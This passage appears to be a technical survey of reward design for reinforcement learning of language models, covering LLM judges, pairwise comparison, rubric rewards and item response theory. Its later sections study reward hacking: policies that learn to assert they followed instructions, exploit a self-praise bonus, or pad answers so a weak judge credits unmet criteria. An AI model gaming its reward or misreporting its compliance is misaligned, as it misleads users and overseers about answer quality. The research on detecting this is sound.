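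An obvious remedy is to drop the division, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did for this reason in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, where they trained on the scores of a reward model. Dropping it doesn't always help. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a single overall grade per answer and tested it on four benchmarks of open-ended requests. GRPO averaged 54.77, and Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, averaged 52.87. Their Dr. GRPO run also changed the treatment of length and removed the KL penalty, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from dropping the division.

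Ties are common, even on a long scale. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to grade answers to 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same grade in 66.5% of pairs, whereas the reference scores tied in 16.1%. Landesberg tested how well the grades select the best of four answers and did not train a policy on them. The correlation between grades and reference scores was 0.47 over the whole dataset but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the agreement was about which prompts had good answers in general. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so it can use only the weaker, within-prompt signal. A judge's overall agreement with human ratings can therefore make it look more useful for training than it is.

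Other judges produce fewer ties. *IRPM* (2026) reports an average tie rate of 8.2% for a judge trained to give independent scores, and averaging eight sampled scores per answer removed many of those ties. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a method that needs less compute, with grades from 0 to 9. They calculated the expected grade, Σ x p(x), from the probability the judge assigned to each possible grade. If the judge gives 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is 7.4. This breaks nearly all ties, but GRPO will treat a difference between 7.40 and 7.41 like a large one if the group contains no larger difference, so finer grades help only if the judge's small differences reflect real differences in quality.

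### Length and style

As with verifiers, a consistent error does more harm than random noise. The best-documented consistent error in judges and reward models is a preference for long answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a run where GRPO training for chat quality doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method that discourages needless length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not require longer answers. GRPO's division by length may account for some of the increase in length.

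*IF-CRITIC* (2025) provides cleaner evidence, because it used GRPO with different rewards. Training on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that outputs a single number, made the policy's answers significantly longer than training on rewards from a critic that had learned to check whether answers follow instructions. Judges that write out their grades also seem to give longer answers higher grades. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), one policy trained on a reward model's scores did well with a language-model judge, but human raters marked it down for verbose answers. For the six other models in that test, the human and machine rankings largely agreed.

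The effect on length is not always large. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained to prefer the answers of larger models. That experiment used fixed pairs of answers, so the policy could not generate longer answers during training and be rewarded for them.

There is less evidence on style from training runs, and the clearest example comes from image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found that maximising a reward model's scores made pictures drift toward a dark style. The drift became much weaker when the researchers kept the same scores but rewarded each picture only for the share of other pictures in its group that it outscored.

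### Comparing answers with each other

The same idea works with a judge that compares two answers to one prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. An answer's reward is its *win rate*, the share of the other answers in the group that it beats, with a tie counting as half a win. If the judge can put eight answers in a clear order, their win rates run from 7/7 down to 0/7 and their advantages from +1.53 to −1.53. Grading each answer separately might have given the same group seven 7s and one 8.

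Judge models can often detect differences between answers that their grades don't show. On 7,000 pairs of answers, Landesberg found that asking the judge to compare the two answers, instead of grading each separately, cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9%. In the 3,662 pairs where the grades tied but the reference scores differed, the comparison picked the better answer 78.5% of the time. But in a stricter test, where the judge compared all four answers to a prompt with one another, comparisons selected worse answers than independent grades did, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

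Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, argue that scoring answers independently limits how finely a judge can tell them apart. A grade of 7 has meaning only against an absolute standard, which the judge has to apply consistently across prompts, criteria and separate calls. Two answers that differ in one useful detail may both deserve a 7, even though the difference is easy to see when they are compared side by side. This seems to describe how judges behave in practice, although expected grades and repeated sampling show that the limit is not fixed.

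OpenRS has the judge list the differences between two answers. The judge then writes weighted criteria based on those differences and gives a verdict on each, from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better). Ordinary code, rather than the judge, computes the weighted average of the verdicts. For example, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 and verdicts of +1, 0 and −2, the first answer scores (3 + 0 − 2)/6 ≈ +0.17.

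Jia and colleagues trained a 235-billion-parameter policy with each of three rewards and kept everything else the same. The policy averaged 68.4 on five benchmarks with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with independent scoring by OpenRS, and 71.3 with pairwise scoring. The pairwise advantage was 5.0 points on JudgeMark-v2 and 2.8 on IFScale, a test of instruction following, but slightly negative on EQ-Bench. In pairwise scoring, the judge also listed the differences between the two answers, which it cannot do when scoring one answer at a time. In tests of the judge alone, average accuracy was 86.1% with independent scores, 87.5% with comparisons but no list, and 89.4% with the full procedure, so more than half of the gain came from the list.

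Shen and colleagues tested comparison more directly with MatrixReward, which compares every pair of answers on each of three to five criteria and records the win rates in a table, with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion. It gives more weight to criteria that separate the current answers and less to criteria that duplicate one another, then combines these weights with each criterion's initial importance. It then constructs an imaginary best answer, with the highest value in every column, and an imaginary worst answer, with the lowest. An answer's reward is its distance from the worst divided by the sum of its distances from both.

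After this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 63.02 across the four benchmarks. When the researchers filled the same table with independent scores and left the rest of the method unchanged, the average was 57.86. Most of the 5.16-point gap came from AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 85.35 with comparisons and 72.33 with independent scores. The difference was less than two points on WildBench and WritingBench. AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate against a fixed opponent's answers, so the training reward resembled the test. The same Qwen model also judged the answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain may be a better fit to that judge's preferences. The experiment is good evidence that a given judge provides a more useful training signal through comparisons than through independent scores, but it can't show how much better a human reader would find the answers.

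### The price of a comparison

A group of G answers needs G grades but G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for a group of eight and 120 for a group of 16. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware. (It did not prevent reward hacking when the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first.) The runs by Shen and colleagues show what the extra computation bought:

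| Method | What the judge returns | Calls per group of eight | Judge tokens in training | Benchmark average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO | One overall grade per answer | 8 | 0.07 billion | 56.09 |
| RRC-SCR | One overall winner per pair | 28 | 0.58 billion | 61.79 |
| MatrixReward, combined calls | A winner on every criterion, in one call per pair | 28 | 0.52 billion | 62.23 |
| MatrixReward, separate calls | A winner on one criterion per call | 112 | 2.00 billion | 63.02 |

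Switching from grades to overall comparisons took about eight times as many tokens and added 5.7 points. Judging each criterion in a separate call took more than three times as many tokens again and added another 1.2 points.

During training, OpenRS reduces the number of comparisons by comparing each answer with only one *anchor*, an answer drawn at random from the group, so the number grows in proportion to the group's size. Scoring still took 45% of each training step's time, more than generating the answers did. *RewardAnything* (2025) has the judge score and rank the whole group in a single call. Guarding against *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, requires more computation. In its benchmark tests, OpenRS judged every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

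Comparisons also discard information about how much better one answer is than another. *RankJudge* (2026) paired good conversations with flawed ones. When judges graded each conversation independently, the two grades differed by more than 4 points on average for the best judge and by less than 1 for the weakest three. Recording only the winner would treat a large gap and a small one the same. This matters less for GRPO, which already removes much of the information about the size of a gap when it divides by the standard deviation. Win rates also average one half in every group, however good or bad the answers are, so the training reward can't show whether the policy is improving. Liu, Yu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

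An overall winner also doesn't show which qualities decided the result. Shen and colleagues give an example with eight love poems and four criteria. One poem won 64% of its comparisons on expressing the requested idea but only 14% on poetic craft, while another won between 36% and 43% on every criterion. Averaging with MatrixReward's weights puts the second poem slightly ahead, at 0.39 to 0.38, but the distance-based reward puts the first ahead, at 0.42 to 0.36.

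However, keeping the criteria separate helped only with a better rule than simple averaging for combining the results. When Shen and colleagues averaged the win rates on the individual criteria, the trained model scored 59.83, below the 61.79 that RRC-SCR reached with one overall verdict per pair.

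## Do rubrics train better models than one overall grade?

A judge that gives one overall grade has to decide what a good answer should contain and how much each part matters. A rubric specifies both before the judge sees any answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) separates methods that apply the same principles to every prompt from methods that write new criteria for each one. A prompt-specific rubric can list facts the answer needs, such as a dose or a warning, that a judge might otherwise overlook.

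### Writing the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini write them for about 20,000 science questions. Each model received a question and a reference answer and had to list 7 to 20 criteria; the rubrics averaged 7.5. Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so that a judge could check it without outside knowledge.

Every criterion belonged to one of four categories. Essential criteria cover facts and safety checks that a valid answer must include. Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness, optional ones cover style or extra depth, and pitfalls are common mistakes. The writing model also suggested weights, but for training the team used one weight per category: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased the pitfalls positively, so an answer earns those points by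 avoiding the mistake.

### From criteria to a reward

In *explicit aggregation*, the judge checks each criterion separately and returns a verdict cⱼ of 1 or 0. With weights wⱼ, the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

R = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

One of the medical questions is about a patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. Here is how a simplified rubric with four criteria would score a group of four answers:

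| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essential: recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Important: explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Optional: notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pitfall: does not advise giving all 780 mEq at once | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
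| GRPO advantage | | +1.10 | +0.27 | +0.27 | −1.63 |

Answer B gives the right dose without explaining it. Answer C gets the same reward for explaining the treatment well, though it never gives the right dose. Under the instructions to the writing model, an answer that lacks an essential fact is invalid, but a weighted sum only deducts points, which the answer can make up on other criteria.

The sum also determines which criteria affect training. *CompoWorld* (2026) shows that after the group's mean reward is subtracted, each criterion contributes its weight times (cⱼ − pⱼ), where pⱼ is the share of the group that passes it. A criterion that every answer passes, or every answer fails, therefore contributes nothing, which is the problem of unanimous groups applied to single criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that between 52% and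 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group, depending on the dataset and the policy.

In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the question, the answer and the whole rubric, then returns a single grade from 1 to 10. This is the Likert reward of the previous section with the rubric added to the judge's prompt. It needs one judge call per answer instead of one per criterion, which is why *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses it while training a rubric writer alongside the policy.

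An outcome reward is a rubric with one criterion, that the final answer matches the reference. If that criterion has a weight of 1, the formula returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Outcome rewards and other rubric rewards differ in reliability because a program can check a number, while most rubric criteria need a language model's judgment.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric rewards for 300 steps, using the same GRPO setup and judge as for their Likert grades. They used HealthBench to test the policies trained on medical questions and GPQA-Diamond to test those trained on science questions. They compared explicit and implicit aggregation with direct grades, reference-guided grades, and a fixed list of four generic criteria, such as correctness and conciseness. Implicit aggregation did best overall. The generic list did poorly, probably because it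 missed what each question required.

The best rubric policy improved on direct grading by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would be a gain of 31%. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice, is better evidence that the benefit extends beyond rubric-style tests, because HealthBench resembles the training reward and GPT-4o-mini was the judge for both training and HealthBench.

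Direct grading is also a weak baseline. The rubrics drew on reference answers that the direct judge never saw, so the gain could come from the references and not from the checklist. The previous section's HealthBench comparison was part of an ablation whose full results help to separate the two:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct (simple Likert) grade | 23.9% |
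| Reference-guided Likert grade | 31.7% |
| Synthetic rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat direct grading by 12.0 points, but showing the judge the reference answer without a rubric beat it by 7.8. The 4.2-point difference between these two methods is a fairer estimate of what the rubric added, because both had access to a reference.

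Without references, the rubrics scored only 0.3 points above reference-guided grading, a margin too small to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even this weakest variant "significantly surpasses" it. In another of their ablations, what appears to be the same setup scored 37.2%, compared with 35.9% here, so two runs can evidently differ by more than a point. The 1.1-point lead of synthetic rubrics over human ones therefore doesn't show that language models write better rubrics than people.

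All three rubric policies in this ablation used implicit aggregation, so the judge still returned a Likert grade and only its input changed. The ablation therefore shows that a rubric can improve an overall grade, but not that a sum of separate verdicts is better than an overall grade.

The rubric seemed to do more than pass on a stronger model's knowledge. In a further set of runs, with slightly more training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics without references and then used them to judge. The policy scored 32.7%, compared with 23.9% when the same model graded directly. Even rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 31.9%. These runs fit two possible explanations. A checklist may help a judge use its existing knowledge, or it may push the policy to cover many separate points, which HealthBench rewards.

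The benefit also depended on the judge. On synthetic medical data, adding a rubric to the judge's prompt raised the policy's score by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and by 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.1 and 0.8 with Qwen judges of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Small judges may gain most, as Gunjal and colleagues argue, but the gains did not shrink steadily as the Qwen judges got larger.

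### Separate verdicts or one informed grade?

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes a theoretical case for judging each criterion separately, based on a model of a judge that compares two answers. If the judge compares them on a single criterion, its choice depends only on the gap between them on that criterion. If it compares them on the whole rubric, that gap is weighted by the criterion's share of the verdict, and differences on other criteria can hide or reverse its effect. In this model, the information a comparison carries about a small gap shrinks with at least the square of that share, so a criterion that makes up a quarter of the overall verdict yields at most a sixteenth of the information it would yield if judged alone.

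Scoring each criterion separately helps a person see where an answer fails, but GRPO still receives one number per answer, because a weighted sum merges the verdicts before the policy can learn from them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) overlooks this when it argues that rubrics give better credit assignment because they keep the dimensions of quality separate. It also cites a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some possible true reward that the set misses completely. The survey uses the proof to argue against single-number rewards, but the proof is about sets of criteria, so it applies to rubrics too.

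So far, the single grade has done better. Gunjal and colleagues found that implicit aggregation, where a judge gives one grade for the whole rubric, beat the weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same when training Qwen3-4B on medical conversations with identical criteria. The policy scored 34.9 on HealthBench's own criteria with the single grade and 32.1 with the weighted sum. On a held-out set of criteria written by physicians, the scores were 36.7 and 26.0. The untrained model scored 54.1 on that set, so both policies had learned to raise the reward partly by giving worse advice. The single grade probably did better in part because a judge that sees the whole list can fail an answer for a missing dose, which a sum with fixed weights can't do.

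### How much do the weights matter?

Category labels seem to matter little with implicit aggregation. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them from their rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. These differences are close to the variation between runs, but there is no sign that the judge needed to know which criteria were important.

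Many criteria may also be redundant. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) randomly deleted a few criteria from each rubric in a reward model's training data and retrained the model. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer, originally 95.65%, changed by at most 0.42 points. The paper argues for shorter rubrics based on the specific differences between a preferred and a rejected answer. About 3,000 examples were enough to train a model to write such rubrics.

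When criterion scores are combined explicitly, the reward depends more on the weights, and researchers have tried adjusting them during training. *CompoWorld*, which trains agents on multi-step tasks, gives more weight to criteria that the policy often fails. Around step 110, the policy's smoothed test score was about 0.75 with this adjustment and 0.70 without it. But reweighting can't help the policy learn to meet a criterion that every rollout fails.

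### Rewards from item response theory

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a model from educational testing. *Item response theory* treats each exam question as evidence about a student's ability. Here, each criterion is evidence about the overall quality z of an answer, and the probability that the answer passes criterion j is

P(pass) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The *difficulty* bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing. The *discrimination* aⱼ determines how sharply the chance rises around that point. A separate network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the training code keeps updating it with the judge's latest verdicts. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts on an answer, combined with a prior assumption that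 quality follows a normal distribution around zero.

Suppose two criteria are worth equal points and both have a discrimination of 1, but one has a difficulty of 0 and the other 2. An answer that passes only one earns half the points, whichever it is. With a standard normal prior, the model estimates z at 0.43 if the answer passed only the easier criterion and at 0.61 if it passed only the harder one, so GRPO can distinguish two answers that would have tied on points.

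The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. This is doubtful for a rubric that asks for both brevity and completeness, since improving one may worsen the other. The method also weights each criterion by how informative it is about overall quality, rather than by how much it matters. A dangerous mistake could count for little if good and bad answers contain it about equally often.

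Yazdani and colleagues tested the method on four sets of rubrics, with GPT-5.5 checking each criterion:

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Average share of available points |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70.0% |
| GRPO with the weighted sum | 73.8% |
| DIVA: more weight to criteria whose scores vary more | 73.1% |
| POW3R: adjusts human weights by how much rollouts differ | 74.7% |
| Item response theory | 75.5% |

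The 1.7-point advantage over plain GRPO is notable because plain GRPO trained directly on the measure in this table. But the gain did not carry over to other models. Item response rewards satisfied a share of criteria 0.2 points lower than plain GRPO on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had only one training run, so even the result on the 4-billion-parameter model needs repeating. On two outside benchmarks, HealthBench and ResearchQA, the advantage was between 0.1 and 0.7 points.

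The savings in computation may be more useful. The model can estimate how informative a criterion will be before the judge checks it, so the training code can skip the least informative ones. Checking only about half of the criteria kept the score within 0.1 points of plain GRPO with the full rubric. When plain GRPO used a random half, its score fell by 2.3 points. On the medical and science sets, skipping the least informative criteria cut judge requests by 49% and shortened each training step by about a quarter.

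### Trained rubric writers and judges with tools

Several studies report gains from rubric training without comparing it to training on an overall grade. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-14B with a rubric reward that used positive and negative points and partial credit. Accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples rose from 36.2% to 50.2%, but the model had also gone through SFT, so the rubric reward may not account for the whole gain. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score on 81 validation prompts from 0.756 to 0.795, but they had picked the best version of the model using the same prompts. When a different judge graded fresh answers, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

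In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare rubrics with a single overall score. They trained a rubric writer and a judge, both based on Qwen3-8B, on pairs of answers with a known preference. The two models trained in turns, and each earned a reward when the resulting scores put the preferred answer ahead. To avoid ties, they scored each criterion as the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". This resolved 98 of 140 ties correctly on one benchmark, compared with 63 for random scores. On another, it resolved 68 of 115, hardly better than the 67 for random scores.

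They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a different reward each time. Its average on AlpacaEval and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, rose from 56.1 to 65.4 with RUBRIC-ARROW and to 63.0 with Skywork, a conventional reward model. How well the judge and rubric writer had been trained mattered at least as much as whether there was a rubric. The average was 63.6 with RUBRIC-ARROW's judge and rubric writer before their own reinforcement learning stage, and 61.9 with RIFL, another rubric-based method, which was lower than with Skywork.

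Even a better-trained judge can still make errors that a short program would avoid. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that requires the letter p at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. A judge that only read the answers preferred the one with 13 every time, whichever came first. Liu and Wang's judge, ReVeR, wrote a one-line program to count the letters and chose correctly in all six runs.

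ReVeR also prevents good style from making up for a broken requirement. Its rubrics divide criteria into hard rules, which an answer either meets or fails, and principles, which the judge grades from 0 to 100. The reward is

R = number of hard rules met + (average grade on the principles)/101

The second term is always below 1, so an answer that meets more hard rules always scores higher, and the principles affect the ranking only among answers that meet the same number of hard rules.

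Using GRPO with this reward, Liu and Wang raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on tests of instruction following and chat from 53.9 to 57.4. They compared it with two other rubric-based reward models, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, but not with an overall grade. Rubric-ARM picked preferred answers more accurately than Rubric-RM (66.3% against 63.9%), but the policy trained with it averaged 51.8, compared with 55.1 for Rubric-RM and 53.9 before training. The Rubric-ARM policy had learned to assert that its answers followed the instructions.

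## Can a model learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers?

A policy that learns to assert that it has followed the instructions, as the one trained with Rubric-ARM did, can raise its reward without giving better answers. This can happen when the judge credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or when it applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) call the first *verifier failure* and the second *rubric-design limitations*, and measure them separately.

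They used GRPO with a weighted-sum rubric reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and another with a strong judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics to detect judging errors. The panel did not influence training. On answers from the policy before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. The same three models also compared answers without seeing a rubric, to detect flaws in the rubrics.

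### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can combine real improvement with mistaken credit. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

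Here is an invented example with five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel judges who accept it, step 125 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| B | 4 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
| C | 3 | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| D | 6 | yes | yes | 0 of 3 |
| E | 2 | no | no | 0 of 3 |

A, B and C are new credits, and B is the only one the whole panel rejects, so the rate is 4/(5 + 4 + 3) = 33%. D doesn't count because the judge had already credited it. The measure is conservative because it requires the whole panel to reject a credit. If two rejections were enough, C would count too and the rate would be 58%.

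With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem with the weak medical judge. Their rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the policy is not getting better at fooling its judge, because a constant number of mistakes makes up a larger share of the new credits when real improvements become rare. The reward curves are clearer evidence. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

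HealthBench showed a similar decline. The weak-judge policy improved from 21.4% before training to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. By the paper's scores, it lost 19% of its gain, although the text reports 25%. The strong-judge policy reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

The panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which averages a grader's performance on passes and on fails. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both, about as high as the panel members. Some of the apparent errors by the strong judge may therefore be mistakes by the panel.

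In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a deliberately flawed reward that added 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They tracked the ordinary rubric score separately. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. Exploitation began at step 68 in one run and step 478 in another, and it began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 when trained without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

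### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from their four main runs in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. One model described the logical mistake in each case, and another sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples here are invented:

| Type of mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
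| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Advises stopping ibuprofen and explains that it can harm the kidneys | "Stop taking ibuprofen." |
| Treating an implication as a statement | 34.6% | Says not to drive after the procedure | "The sedative takes hours to wear off." |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Says to take the tablets with food | "Take the tablets at the same time each day." |

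The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions. The instructions already required both judges to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, so a clearer instruction would probably not be enough. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent mistakes of the first type, but not the other two.

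### When to stop training

Running a panel of three large models at every checkpoint is expensive. The *self-internalization gap* needs only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated the average log-probability per token that the same policy assigned to those answers, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without:

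Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy is about equally likely to write these answers whether or not it sees the rubric.

This is useful because the answers written with the rubric were good from the start. In medicine, the panel gave the original model's answers 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. While the gap narrows, the policy is learning to write answers that good without seeing the rubric. If the gap widens again while the reward keeps rising, the policy is probably earning its reward in some other way.

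Across the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the weak-judge runs, the gap was narrowest in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. Developers can therefore save checkpoints and keep the one where the gap is narrowest. In tests with three policy sizes, the checkpoint chosen this way scored at most 0.13% below the panel's highest score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The difference was small because the panel's score fell only slightly after its peak.

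But the gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric is incomplete. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric rated the policy as worse than before.

### Why a stronger judge was not enough

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the original model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the three panel judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average grades, from 1 to 7, show where the policy had changed:

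| Quality, graded without the rubric | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger training judge reduced the damage. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall grade in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

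The remaining decline probably occurs because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to content that should be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer needs, but not every false or irrelevant statement it might contain. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for content that should be present, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

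As the policy met more of the criteria for included content, its answers contained more claims, including more false ones, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how well it met these criteria. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. This evidence is correlational, and each setup had only one training run.

The instructions also told the judges without the rubric to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favors shorter answers, so the 78.4% isn't a neutral measure of what readers would prefer. On HealthBench questions, the overall grade fell by only 0.24 points, and the original model won 57% of the comparisons with a clear result. HealthBench rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content (22.5%),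 which may partly explain the smaller decline, though the questions also differ.

### Can better judging prevent it?

Using several judges can help, but averaging their grades can also give worse results than using one judge alone. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical rubrics. Averaging the grades of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a HealthBench score of 30.7%, compared with 33.8% from DeepSeek alone. Their method, RaRE, gives less weight to a judge whose probabilities are spread over several grades. If the judges' grades differ by more than a set amount, it replaces the rollout's reward with the group's average, so that the rollout has an advantage of zero. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, RaRE gave a score of 36.4%, compared with 33.9% for the best single judge.

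This result may depend on the settings. In a test with the first pair of judges on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the policy scored 31.4% with no filter, 27.3% when the filter removed 2% of rollouts, 33.0% at 5%, and 30.1% at 9%, so variation between runs could be as large as the gain at 5%. On GPQA-Diamond, RaRE's lead over the best single judge was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. Even a reliable ensemble would keep any mistake that its judges share, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same mix of mistakes in both of their ensembles.

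Another approach gives the judge less to decide. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. A judge scores the remaining criteria. It isn't given the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and credit a response that didn't include it.

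This method gave undeserved credit for 18.0% of criteria on responses written to fool the system, compared with 21.2% without the program and 22.4% when the extracting model could see the correct values. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% in all three cases. The model trained with this method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than one trained with a check of the final answer alone. Program checks should help most with loose matching and partial credit, but they can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rubric quality can become a bottleneck.

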